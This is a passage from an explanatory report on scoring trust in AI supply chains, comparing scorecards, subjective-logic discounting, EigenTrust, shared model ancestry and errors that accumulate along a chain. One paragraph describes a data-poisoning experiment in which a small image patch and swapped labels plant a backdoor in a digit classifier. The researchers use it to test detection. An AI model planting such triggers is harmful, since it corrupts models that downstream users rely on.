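Cirne and Calambur calculate the trust score separately from the points in the game, returning to a weighted checklist with measures such as uptime, crashes, and correct and incorrect predictions. Yes-or-no items, such as whether customers can see a report on the training data, count as 1 or 0. Faults have negative weights, and a cap keeps the total between −1 and 1. Their simulated example comes to 0.635557, but the weights are chosen by hand, so the six decimal places overstate its precision. The provider can recalculate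 the score over time, and Cirne and Calambur expect a customer to leave if it swings widely, but nothing in the game changes the score directly.

Counting evidence is a simpler way to learn from repeated dealings. Each time the insurer checks one of the assistant's answers, it can add one to r or s and recalculate the opinion.

### What the numbers mean

The main differences between the methods are in what the designer has to assume and what the buyer gets:

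| Method | Source of the weights or starting assumption | Missing evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | OpenSSF's view of each risk | The check is inconclusive | An index |
| SkillFortify | Bhardwaj's defaults, which users can change | Counts against a new skill for community, but in its favour for history | An index with four levels |
| Evidence counts | The base rate and W | Raises uncertainty | A probability, if the tests resemble real use |
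| Cirne and Calambur's score | The provider's choice | An absent yes-or-no item counts as 0; predictions nobody can classify drop out | An index |

Missing evidence can be mistaken for a bad score or a good one. Scorecard shows a question mark when it can't score a check, for example when a project has no releases to sign. OpenSSF's published data files record this as −1, which means "inconclusive" rather than a very low score. But *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) reports that Scorecard gave a 10 to packages with no GitHub workflows, the automated scripts it was supposed to examine. A package without these scripts can't have unsafe ones, so the 10 is defensible, but it isn't evidence of good practice.

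The methods also treat old evidence differently. In SkillFortify, a neglected skill's score falls towards 0, as if its age were evidence that it was bad. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty when there is no new evidence, which moves the expected value towards the base rate. Their approach seems better for the insurer, because a year-old test leaves the insurer less certain about the assistant without showing that it has become worse.

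An index is a number on a scale that its designer invented. At most, SkillFortify scores rank skills, and the ranking can change with the weights. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a skill has an 80% chance of being safe, or that it is twice as safe as a skill with 0.4. A ranking may be enough for the software firm's shortlist, but the underwriter needs a probability, and only counts of evidence come close to supplying one. Separate tests are needed to find out whether any of these scores predicts real failures.

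An index can also measure something narrower than trustworthiness. In *Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions*, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019) rate the information that a buyer has about each contributor to a model. A judge scores the information's quantity, accuracy and freshness from 1 to 4 each. The contributor's score is √(quantity × √(accuracy × freshness)), so quantity has as much influence as the other two together. A dataset with 3 for quantity, 2 for accuracy and 3 for freshness would score 2.71. The annotation company could do careless work and still get a perfect 4 by providing full, verified and current records of it. Barclay and colleagues present the score as a way to rank transparency, and a buyer should use it only for that.

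### One number or a profile?

A publisher could give buyers a profile that lists each measure separately with its own evidence, instead of a single score. OpenSSF warns that Scorecard's total doesn't show what a project does or fails to do, since different combinations of marks can produce the same total. The total can also change when OpenSSF adds or refines a check, even if the project hasn't changed.

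In the trial by Rutinowski and colleagues, the language model GPT-3 averaged 3.19 and the dataset DukeMTMC averaged 3.12. GPT-3's developer had published neither the model nor its training data, while DukeMTMC's best-known fault was that it invaded people's privacy. A buyer might accept a closed model but refuse a dataset that invades privacy, and the two averages don't show this difference.

A profile lets each buyer, as the trustor, apply its own priorities, which a published total leaves out. OpenSSF (2024) describes a system in which Scorecard produces detailed results and a program applies the user's policy to them. The software firm could reject any abandoned package but ignore whether a package's developers come from more than one organisation.

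Separate measures are also more useful to researchers than a total score, because they make it possible to study which practices matter. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* notes that Scorecard's public data service released only normalised scores, not the raw details behind them, and that a model with more detail might have given different results. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) studies npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and uses Scorecard's 18 practices as separate measures.

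The argument against a profile is that somebody still has to turn it into a decision. OpenSSF scans a million projects each week, and nobody can read 18 results for each of them. A small firm without a security specialist may count the checks passed, which gives every check the same weight. Scorecard's designers probably know more about the relative risks than that firm does, so their weights, though debatable, are likely to be better than equal weights.

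A profile often can't rank two suppliers, because one is clearly better only if it is at least as good on every measure. If four measures were unrelated and had no ties, only one pair of suppliers in eight would have a clear winner. With 18 measures, only one pair in 131,072 would. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, so clear winners would be more common, but most buyers would still have to decide which measures matter most.

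A buyer eventually needs a single answer, but the publisher doesn't have to calculate it. A hub or marketplace should publish the profile, with the date and amount of evidence behind each measure, and offer a default total for buyers who want one. It should apply the vetoes before calculating the total and let buyers change the weights. The insurer could then give popularity no weight, and a skill that steals passwords would fail however many people had installed it.

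## How do trust scores combine along a chain?

The insurer can test the assistant directly, but it knows the laboratory and the annotation company only through what other firms say about them, so it has to decide how much of those firms' trust to adopt. It also has to judge a product made of many parts, each with its own score. A rule that works for one of these problems can give absurd results for the other.

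### Is trust transitive?

A relation is transitive if it carries over from link to link. For example, if A is taller than B, and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Reliance is also transitive. Christianson (2013) points out in *Living in an Impossible World* that someone who relies on Bob also relies, knowingly or not, on whoever Bob relies on.

Trust would be dangerous if it were transitive. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object that one party could then add to another's trust assumptions without its consent or even its knowledge. For example, if the tuning firm hired a careless subcontractor, the insurer would automatically trust that subcontractor too. They argue that supposed proofs of transitivity need logical assumptions that are hard to accept, and that people often confuse trust with other relations that are transitive.

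Christianson reconstructs a proof that trust is transitive to show where the proof fails. Alice trusts Bob about a claim if she would believe it on hearing that Bob had said it. Suppose Bob trusts Carol, and Alice hears Carol make a claim. Alice reasons that Bob has good judgement and would believe Carol if he were listening, so she should believe Carol too.

The mistake is to assume that Carol's words would mean the same to Bob as to Alice. In Christianson's example, which he adapted from the earlier paper, Carol holds a backup copy of Bob's secret key. Her machine is about to lose power while Bob is offline, so she asks Alice to tell him that his key is a certain string of digits. Bob will take this to mean that Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice believes the digits are the key. Bob hasn't betrayed Alice's trust, because he has told her nothing.

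Something similar could happen in a supply chain. The laboratory might tell the tuning firm that a base model is "ready for release", which both firms understand to mean ready for use with the laboratory's own filters. If the insurer read the same sentence, it might think the model was safe without the filters.

Even an honest recommendation can mislead. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always looked after his car well. But Carol did so because she is attracted to him, and Alice gets worse service. An annotation company might assign its best staff to a famous laboratory and its trainees to everyone else. The tuning firm would then be wrong to trust the company just because the laboratory rightly does.

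According to Jøsang, trust can pass along a chain if each party trusts the next to judge the one after it, and if all the judgements concern the same activity. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, go further and call trust transitive, "albeit with some reduction". But reducing trust isn't enough if Jøsang's conditions aren't met. If an auditor has only checked that a model writes fluent English, trust based on that check, however much reduced, isn't evidence that the model understands exclusions.

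Jøsang and Christianson disagree less than they seem to. Christianson objects to trust that spreads automatically, but he allows Alice to believe a claim that Bob makes to her directly. The garage example is still a problem for Jøsang's scheme, because Bob recommended the garage to her honestly. Alice would have to trust his recommendations less, to allow for the chance that his experience was unusual.

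Another solution is to replace transitive trust with guarantees. *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution* describes a scheme called trust*, in which parties that already trust each other provide an electronic version of a real-world guarantee. The software firm could guarantee the tuning firm's work to the insurer, while the tuning firm guaranteed the annotation company's work to the software firm. The insurer would then only have to trust the software firm to pay. This is a good way to share financial losses if the guarantors can afford them, but it wouldn't make the assistant's answers more accurate.

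### Trust in work and trust in recommendations

Jøsang calls trust in someone to do a job functional trust, and trust in someone's recommendations referral trust. The tuning firm may train models well but choose annotators badly. An auditor may be a good judge of models without being able to train one. The insurer therefore needs two entries for the tuning firm:

- T(insurer, tuning firm, training models, October)
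- T(insurer, tuning firm, judging annotation companies, October)

Longer chains require trust in skills that the insurer can check less often. Suppose a trade association recommends an auditor, and the auditor recommends a model. The insurer has to trust the association to judge auditors, which is a different skill from judging models. The insurer can check the model's answers every day, but it might learn only a few times a year whether an auditor's verdict was right, and hardly ever whether the association picked a good auditor.

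### Discounting a second-hand opinion

In subjective logic, discounting weakens an opinion according to the buyer's trust in its source. Let the buyer's opinion of an auditor be (b₁, d₁, u₁), and the auditor's opinion of a model be (b₂, d₂, u₂). The buyer's derived opinion of the model is:

- b = b₁ × b₂
- d = b₁ × d₂
- u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

Suppose the insurer has followed up 18 of the auditor's past verdicts and found 16 right and 2 wrong. With the usual starting weight of 2, its opinion of the auditor is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The auditor has asked the model 38 questions about exclusions and received 36 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so its opinion of the model is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The insurer's derived belief in the model is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, its disbelief is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and its uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

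The insurer's disbelief in the auditor has become uncertainty about the model, which is sensible because a report from a bad auditor doesn't show that the model is bad. With a base rate of 0.5, the insurer's expected value for the model is 0.84, compared with the auditor's 0.925.

Hearing the results second-hand leaves the insurer with an opinion of (0.72, 0.04, 0.24), which is as uncertain as one based on just over six tests of its own, even though the auditor ran 38. More testing by the auditor would hardly help, since the insurer's uncertainty can't fall below the 0.2 that comes from its doubts about the auditor. The insurer could reach 0.2 with eight tests of its own. It might also check more of the auditor's old verdicts, which would make every later report from the auditor more useful.

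Now suppose the insurer doesn't know the auditor and relies on the trade association's opinion of it. If that opinion and the insurer's opinion of the association are both (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), discounting again gives (0.576, 0.032, 0.392), about as much evidence as three direct tests would provide. With ten such intermediaries, the uncertainty would be 0.90 and the expected value 0.55, close to the base rate.

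Negative opinions weaken along the chain in the same way. If the auditor's opinion of a poor model is (0.1, 0.85, 0.05), the expected value rises from 0.125 for the auditor to 0.20 after one intermediary and 0.26 after two. A supplier with a poor model would therefore benefit from a longer chain. The insurer can prevent this by setting a maximum for uncertainty as well as a minimum for the expected value.

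Adding a second auditor in parallel reduces uncertainty, whereas adding a second intermediary increases it. If another equally trusted auditor reached the same opinion of the good model, fusing the two derived opinions would cut the insurer's uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.14. This reduction is valid only if the two auditors worked from separate evidence.

### Multiplication, discounting and the weakest link

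The simplest rules multiply the scores or take the lowest one. The table compares these rules with discounting for chains in which every link scores 0.9. For discounting, each link has a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and the figures are expected values with a base rate of 0.5.

| Links | Multiplication | Discounting | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
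| 20 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Multiplying trust scores along a chain moves the combined score toward zero as the chain gets longer. Discounting moves the result toward complete uncertainty, so the combined score approaches the base rate. The weakest-link rule uses the lowest score in the chain, so length itself makes no difference.

Each rule is correct under a different assumption about how parts fail. Multiplication gives the probability that a product works if a fault in any part would break it and the parts fail independently. If a hundred such parts each have a 10% chance of failing, at least one will almost certainly fail.

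The weakest-link rule gives the right probability if the weakest part fails whenever any other part does. This is the best possible case, because the chain can't be more reliable than its weakest part. Two parts that each work with probability 0.9 will both work with probability 0.81 if they are independent, and with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 in general. The rule also fits the case where an attacker makes one attempt and chooses the weakest target.

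Discounting assumes that an unreliable source provides no information. In the auditor example, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.84, as if the insurer used the auditor's estimate with probability 0.8 and the base rate otherwise. This value would be too high if the auditor took bribes to praise bad models, since its praise would then be a reason for suspicion.

The insurer therefore needs both multiplication, which suits a chain of parts, and discounting, which suits a chain of reports. It can discount the reports it receives about the base model, the fine-tuning and the assistant's code, then multiply the results to judge the whole assistant.

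Multiplying trust scores becomes impractical for products with very many components. The typical AI software stack that Cesarano and Monperrus traced has 11,508 packages. If each had a 99.99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all were sound would be only 32%. Raising that to 90% would require each package to have about a 99.999% chance of being sound, and nobody can measure a package's reliability that finely. Many faults would also never affect the assistant, so multiplying the scores of every package would exaggerate the danger.

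### One dependency or a hundred

SkillFortify combines two of these rules. A skill often depends on other skills, which have dependencies of their own. Bhardwaj multiplies the skill's own score by the lowest score among all of them:

T_eff(s) = T(s) × min T(d)

Here T(s) is the skill's own score, and d ranges over every direct and indirect dependency. Bhardwaj calls the method multiplicative and writes that a chain is "only as strong as the product of its links", but the formula multiplies only two numbers. A skill that scores 0.9 and has one dependency at 0.9 gets 0.81, which is in SkillFortify's top level. With a hundred dependencies at 0.9, it still gets 0.81. The product of the hundred dependencies' scores alone would be about 0.00003.

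Bhardwaj introduces the rule partly to avoid counting a dependency twice when two other skills share it. Multiplying the scores would also avoid this if each dependency were listed only once. Bhardwaj also proves that the combined score can't fall below the square of the lowest individual score, however many dependencies there are.

This encourages authors to replace their worst dependency but not to use fewer dependencies. Removing 99 of the hundred equally good dependencies would not raise an author's score, even though each one has a publisher whose account an attacker could take over.

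Full multiplication would give the skill a score of 0.23 with only 13 dependencies at 0.9, placing it in the bottom level along with anonymous malware. SkillFortify's scores are also not probabilities, so multiplying many of them has no clear meaning. The minimum is a reasonable choice for a tool that ranks skills, but the marketplace should show the number of dependencies beside it.

### A ranking for the whole network

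EigenTrust, an algorithm that Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, uses a whole network of ratings instead of a single chain. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where users needed to avoid fake files. It has three steps:

1. Each party i subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with party j from its satisfactory ones. A negative result counts as 0.
2. Party i divides each result by the total of its results, so that its ratings of others add up to 1. Its rating of j is c_ij.
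3. The algorithm finds global scores t that satisfy t_j = Σ_i c_ij t_i.

The third step means that a party's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's own score. In matrix form, the vector of scores t satisfies t = Cᵀt, so it is an eigenvector of Cᵀ, hence the name. A program can find t by starting with any party's ratings and applying the equation repeatedly. If the network is well enough connected, the scores settle at the same values whichever party's ratings the program starts with.

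Suppose three tuning firms, A, B and C, exchange datasets. C is the only one that works on insurance.

| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| **Global score** | **0.375** | **0.417** | **0.208** |

B's score, for example, is 1 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.208 = 0.417. B ranks highest, although C has had four times as much net success with A as with B. If C follows the global ranking, it will choose B, which has served it less well.

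The global ranking is the same for every party, so it doesn't reflect who is asking. Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in Computer Systems*, argues against treating trust as a property of a system in this way. He holds that trust makes sense only from the viewpoint of a particular person judging the risks. The ranking also leaves out the activity, since the firms rate each other's datasets in general and not for insurance. A newcomer with no dealings of its own could still find the list useful, but C should prefer its own experience.

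EigenTrust also merges functional and referral trust, because a firm that supplies good data automatically gets more influence over everyone else's score. A supplier with 100 good deliveries and 100 bad ones gets the same rating as one with no deliveries. Since the scores must add up to 1, they show only relative standing, so some firm would still rank highest in a network of careless firms. Song and Barber add that reputation systems of this kind are vulnerable to fake identities and collusion.

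### Passing trust through a neural network

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, apply discounting inside a model. A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results. PaTAS runs a parallel calculation with opinions. It discounts the opinion about each input by the opinion about the corresponding weight, then averages the results. For a neuron with two inputs, the opinion about its output is:

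T_out = (T_w1 ⊗ T_x1) ⊕ (T_w2 ⊗ T_x2)

The symbol ⊗ stands for discounting and ⊕ for fusion. The system repeats these operations through every layer until it reaches the model's answer, which it doesn't change.

PaTAS bases its opinions about the weights leading into a neuron on how much training corrects them. It counts repeated large corrections as evidence against the weights and small corrections as evidence in their favour. It also takes into account how far the user trusts the training labels. The final opinion concerns whether an answer rests on reliable evidence, not the probability that the answer is correct.

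In one experiment, Ouattara and colleagues poisoned a third of a set of handwritten digits by adding a small patch to the images and swapping the labels of the sixes and nines. The trained model misread 99% of patched sixes, but on clean images its accuracy was 97.6% for sixes and 98.0% for threes. PaTAS gave the clean sixes a trust value of only 0.503, compared with 0.884 for the threes, exposing a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. However, the researchers had given PaTAS information about which pixels and labels were corrupted, which a buyer wouldn't have.

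A second experiment was closer to a buyer's position because the system had no information about which labels to trust. When the researchers changed 10% of the labels at random, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 94.7% and trust fell from 0.998 to 0.682. But trust stayed at about 0.68 when they changed 30% or 50%, so it could indicate that labels had been changed but not how many. Anyone who still had the training data could better estimate the share of changed labels by counting those that contradicted the model's confident predictions. This gave estimates of 9.9%, 28.8% and 46.1% for the three levels.

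The trust values also depend on a threshold that separates large corrections from small ones. On a medical dataset that the researchers treated as fully trustworthy, the value was 0.88 with one threshold and 0.62 with another. The insurer could therefore compare two suppliers' values only if both suppliers had used the same settings and a similar model.

PaTAS isn't ready for the insurer's assistant. It needs access to the model's internal workings during training. Ouattara and colleagues also leave transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to future work. In their tests on a small network, training ran at about 7 steps per second with PaTAS and about 2,200 without it, though they regard the slowdown as an engineering problem that others could fix.

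### Combining a whole argument

A buyer usually has to combine parts, reports and alternatives in a single judgement. Safety engineers set out such judgements as assurance arguments, diagrams that connect a main claim to smaller claims and then to evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give every claim an opinion and every type of connection its own operator. "Compositional" means that the confidence in the main claim follows from the confidence in its parts and the way they connect. The insurer could use their operators as follows:

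| Connection | Operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All the claims must hold | Multiplication | The model is accurate, and compression hasn't damaged it |
| Any one claim is enough | Co-multiplication, the equivalent of "or" | The output filter or a clerk will stop a leak |
| Several sources support one claim | Fusion | Two auditors tested the same model |
| One claim supports another | Conditional deduction | Good test results support good answers to customers |

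Multiplying opinions increases disbelief as a product gains necessary parts, whereas discounting them reduces disbelief as a report passes through more intermediaries. For example, if two necessary parts each have a disbelief of 0.05, multiplication gives a combined disbelief of 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0975.

Conditional deduction makes doubts about an inference explicit by requiring two opinions about the conclusion, one if the supporting claim is true and one if it is false. Suppose, in ordinary probabilities, that the insurer is 84% sure the model states exclusions correctly in tests. If it does, the chance that it also does so for real customers is 90%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. The probability that it states exclusions correctly for real customers is then 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.79. A simple trust score doesn't account for the difference between test questions and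 real ones.

In their worked example, Herd and colleagues assign each inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when the supporting claim is true. Even with perfect evidence, the opinion of the main claim is only (0.86, 0, 0.14), because uncertainty accumulates over several inferences. With mixed evidence, it is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). One piece of that evidence has a disbelief of 0.3, but it affects the result only slightly because it supports one of two alternative safety measures and the evidence for the other is stronger. SkillFortify's minimum cannot represent a backup, so a weak spare part would lower a product's score as much as an equally weak essential part.

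Herd and colleagues chose the opinions themselves, so these figures illustrate the method but don't test it. Their list of operators also leaves out discounting, so the insurer would have to discount each supplier's evidence before entering it. Larger arguments require someone to supply more opinions. Herd and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners' main concerns about quantitative methods were the extra effort and the lack of guidance.

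The method also requires knowing which pieces of evidence are independent. Multiplication, co-multiplication and the usual form of fusion all assume independence, but Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often false, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or model.

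## Why do many interacting actors make trust harder to measure?

Even with an accurate trust score for every supplier and artifact it knew about, the insurer couldn't work out how far to trust the assistant, because separate scores leave out how the suppliers affect each other. Two suppliers may have inherited the same fault, or two good parts may work badly together.

### Shared ancestors

Most of the models that people build applications from are closely related. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and identified 2,975 models that the applications used directly. They then automatically traced the fine-tuning links from each model to the models it came from and the models other developers had made from it. Of the 109,211 models this search covered, 98,436 (about 90%)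 descended from just 161. Most lines of descent had no more than two rounds of fine-tuning, but the deepest, for Cohere's Command R model, had 40.

The 90% figure probably overstates how concentrated the whole hub is, because a search that starts with models in use and follows their family links will mostly find large families. The links also come from what developers wrote on their models' pages, so a model whose developer didn't name its parent looks like the start of a new family. Datasets are much harder to trace. Ma and colleagues found an upstream or downstream link for only 68 of 2,406 datasets, which they attribute to poor documentation.

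Models from different families can share code. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 software packages for language models, of which more than 1,300 depended, directly or indirectly, on a single library called transformers. A serious flaw in that library could affect two assistants whose base models are unrelated.

### When suppliers fail together

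Suppose an underwriter covers ten insurers, each with an assistant from a different supplier, and each assistant is sound with probability 0.95. If the assistants are independent, the probability that all ten are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the probability that all ten are faulty is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

If all ten come from one base model, and each is sound exactly when the base model is, then there is a 95% chance that all ten are sound and a 5% chance that all ten are faulty. The middle column of the table shows a less extreme case. The base model is sound with probability 97% and each supplier's own work with probability 97.9%, so each assistant is again sound with probability 95%.

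| | Independent | Partly shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty assistants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All ten sound | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| More than three faulty | 0.1% | 3% | 5% |
| All ten faulty | 1 in 10 trillion | 3% | 5% |

If each faulty assistant costs the underwriter £1 million, the average cost is £500,000 in every column. With independent assistants, a reserve of £3 million would almost always be enough. With a shared base model, the underwriter would have a 5% chance of owing £10 million. The ten trust scores are the same in both cases, so the underwriter can't tell from them how large a reserve to hold.

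Shared ancestry makes parts more likely to all work or all fail together, which helps a buyer that needs every part to work but hurts one that wants a backup. If the insurer runs two assistants and needs only one to be right, both will be faulty in 1 of 400 cases if they are independent, but in 1 of 20 if each is faulty exactly when their shared base model is. Similarly, a filter that checks the assistant's answers may miss the mistakes the assistant tends to make if the software firm built the filter from the assistant's base model.

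Two models with a common ancestor don't necessarily share a particular fault, since fine-tuning may have removed it from one of them. The insurer can estimate how much the two assistants' faults overlap by giving both the same 1,000 questions. If each gets 50 wrong and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about two or three questions. If they are both wrong on 40, the second assistant is a poor backup for the first, whether the cause is a shared ancestor or that those 40 questions are hard for any model.

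### Counting the same evidence twice

Fusion combines several opinions about the same claim into one. When the opinions come from separate evidence, fusion amounts to adding up the successes and failures behind them. If two opinions have uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the uncertainty of the result is:

u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Suppose two auditors each report that the assistant passed 8 of 10 tests. With the usual starting weight of 2, each report gives an uncertainty of 0.17. If the auditors asked different questions, the insurer has 16 passes in 20 tests, and the uncertainty correctly falls to 0.09. If the second auditor only reviewed the first one's results, the insurer still has 8 passes in 10, and the uncertainty should stay at 0.17.

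| What the two reports describe | Evidence | b | d | u | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test of 10 questions | 8 passes in 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Two separate tests, or one test counted twice | 16 passes in 20 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

The mistake makes the insurer more confident but hardly changes the expected value, so it is easy to overlook. If ten customers of the software firm all quoted the same test, fusing their reports would reduce the uncertainty to 0.02, as if someone had asked 100 questions.

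Subjective logic has another form of fusion for reports that share all their evidence. It averages the opinions, so two identical reports leave the uncertainty at 0.17. Knowing which form to use is difficult, and neither gives the right figure when the reports share only some of their evidence. If four of the ten questions were the same in both audits, the auditors asked 16 different questions between them, and the right uncertainty is 0.11. The insurer can calculate this only if the auditors disclose their questions. A buyer should therefore ask for the test items, or at least a hash of each one, along with the exact version of the model that the auditor tested.

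News coverage causes the same problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map the organisations involved in AI. It found 35 documents from 18 publishers about one event, a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A tool that counted each document as evidence against the company would record 35 failures instead of one. The paper avoids this by merging reports of the same kind of relationship between the same two organisations in the same month.

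### How explanations degrade along a chain

An insurer that rejects a claim may have to say which facts counted against the claimant. If several companies' models contributed to the decision, the insurer has to combine those companies' explanations into its own. Hopkins and colleagues studied how accurate such a combined explanation would be, using the example of a tool that helps an employer choose whom to hire.

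Local linear explanations estimate how much a small change in each input would change a model's output. A popular method, LIME, alters the input slightly many times and fits a straight line to the results. When one company's model feeds into another's, each company explains its own model, and the second combines the two explanations using the chain rule from calculus. For example, suppose one more year of experience raises the first model's rating of a candidate by 2 points, and each point raises the second model's hiring score by 3. An extra year then raises the hiring score by 6. If both companies overestimate their figures by 10%, their combined estimate is 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high.

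The first theorem in the paper concerns random errors instead of consistent overestimates. Take a single line of d models, and let e_up be the average squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream. The error at the downstream end, e_down, then satisfies:

e_down ≤ A^(d−1) × e_up + B × (1 + A + A² + … + A^(d−2))

A and B are constants that depend on how strongly each model responds to its inputs and how large each company's errors are. The first term is the original error after it has passed through the chain, and the second is the error that the other companies add. The theorem assumes that the models are smooth, and that each company's errors average zero and don't depend on anything upstream.

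Hopkins and colleagues base their warning about exponential growth on this result, but the limit grows exponentially only if A is greater than 1. With invented values of A = 2, B = 1 and e_up = 1, the limit for a chain of five models is 31. If A is 0.5 instead, the limit is about 1.9, and it never exceeds 2 however long the chain is. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every long chain gives bad explanations, and a regulator would need to estimate A for each chain.

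The experiments extended this to models with several parents. Hopkins and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial data with 12 features and arranged them in trees of different depths and widths. For each of 100 inputs, they compared one explanation computed with access to the whole chain and another assembled from the separate models' explanations. They repeated this in 50 trials.

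As the trees became deeper or wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions. The typical error also grew, though it seemed to shrink slightly for the tenth of inputs with the smallest errors. Hopkins and colleagues then calculated how much a person would have to change their circumstances to reverse the decision, and found that people who followed the assembled explanation would have to make larger changes. For example, a rejected applicant might spend a year on a qualification when a few months of something else would have been enough.

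The networks were much smaller than commercial models, and Hopkins and colleagues accept that the training conditions were not necessarily realistic. They argue that this doesn't matter because they were testing the explanations, not the predictions. A company at the end of the chain could also avoid the problem by explaining the whole chain directly. The obstacle is partly financial, because each explanation would require hundreds or thousands of queries to the upstream models, which could multiply the company's costs a hundredfold or more.

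Hopkins and colleagues believe the result is a warning about passing any kind of information along a chain. That seems plausible, but the theorem gives no estimate of how quickly trust scores lose accuracy, because a trust score isn't a slope and doesn't combine by the chain rule.

### How upstream choices limit downstream ones

The second part of the same paper concerns fairness. Suppose the laboratory trains its base model so that the output hardly depends on a person's sex, and the tuning firm wants the output of its own version to hardly depend on age. Hopkins and colleagues show that the tuning firm can remove the laboratory's kind of fairness through further training instead of inheriting it, but doing so may make its model worse in other ways.

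In their mathematical model, the base model turns each input into a set of features, and its output is a weighted sum of them. The tuning firm keeps the features and chooses new weights, r. Let ε_base be the most that the base model's output changes with sex, after allowing for other relevant facts, and let ε_tuned be the same quantity for the tuned model. Let η be the most that the tuned model's output changes with age. The theorem sets a minimum and a maximum for the overall size of the new weights, ‖r‖:

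(ε_tuned / ε_base) × C ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η × D

C and D are also constants. If the tuning firm undoes the laboratory's constraint, ε_tuned rises, and so does the minimum. If the firm requires a small η, the maximum falls. Either change narrows the range between the minimum and maximum, and the most accurate weights may lie outside it.

Hopkins and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a set of images that show land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The models had to identify the type of bird. The background played the part of a sensitive characteristic such as race or sex, because it was correlated with the right answer but shouldn't affect it. Both the base models and the tuned models had one of three fairness rules:

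- The model should answer "water bird" equally often for both backgrounds.
- It should have the same rate of false positives for both.
- It should have the same rates of true and false positives for both.

The researchers varied how strictly training enforced each rule, and trained over 10,000 models. The stricter the rule on the base model, the more accuracy the tuned model lost for a given level of fairness. The rule chosen upstream affected this trade-off more than the rule chosen downstream. Using the same rule at both stages gave no consistent advantage.

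Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of each model, according to the fuller version of their paper. This matches the theorem, which also fixes the features, but it gives the tuning firm unusually little freedom. A firm that retrained every layer might be less influenced by the laboratory. The experiment also used a single small image dataset, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a language model.

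Hopkins and colleagues stress that a laboratory that imposes no fairness rule on its base model has also made a choice that affects everyone downstream, so the experiment isn't an argument against such rules. But the insurer can't assume that the base model's fairness score applies to the assistant. Tuning may have removed the property that earned the score, or keeping that property may have made the assistant worse at something the insurer cares about more.

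### Sound parts, unsound whole

A product can fail even when every supplier keeps its promises. Suppose the tuning firm's model states exclusions correctly, and the software firm adds a privacy filter that deletes any sentence about a customer's health. A customer asks whether her travel insurance covers a cancelled trip. The model writes: "Yes, it does. It doesn't cover cancellations caused by your asthma." The filter deletes the second sentence, so the customer sees only the first.

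The model was accurate and the filter did what its specification required. Suppose each does its job 99% of the time, one question in ten needs an answer that mentions the customer's health, and the filter always deletes the vital sentence from those answers. Customers then get a correct answer only about 88% of the time, compared with the estimate of about 98% from multiplying the two figures.

Multiplication gives the probability that every part meets its own specification. The specifications must fit together for this to equal the probability that the product works, and nobody at the tuning firm or the software firm was assigned to check that they did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about law, explaining that a risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and may not appear until a customer uses the product.

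The insurer can find such faults by testing the assembled assistant with its own documents and realistic questions. This is the best evidence it can get, but it applies only to that combination of parts. If each of five suppliers has three versions of its product in use, there are 3^5 = 243 possible combinations. Testing one combination gives little evidence about the others if the fault comes from how the parts interact.

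### Beyond the accountability horizon

A company can't check how two parts fit together if it doesn't know that one of them exists. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what an organisation can see of the chain it belongs to. It lists this limited visibility among the difficulties of deciding who is responsible for a system's results. According to a review of the paper in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, often no single party can legitimately be held accountable.

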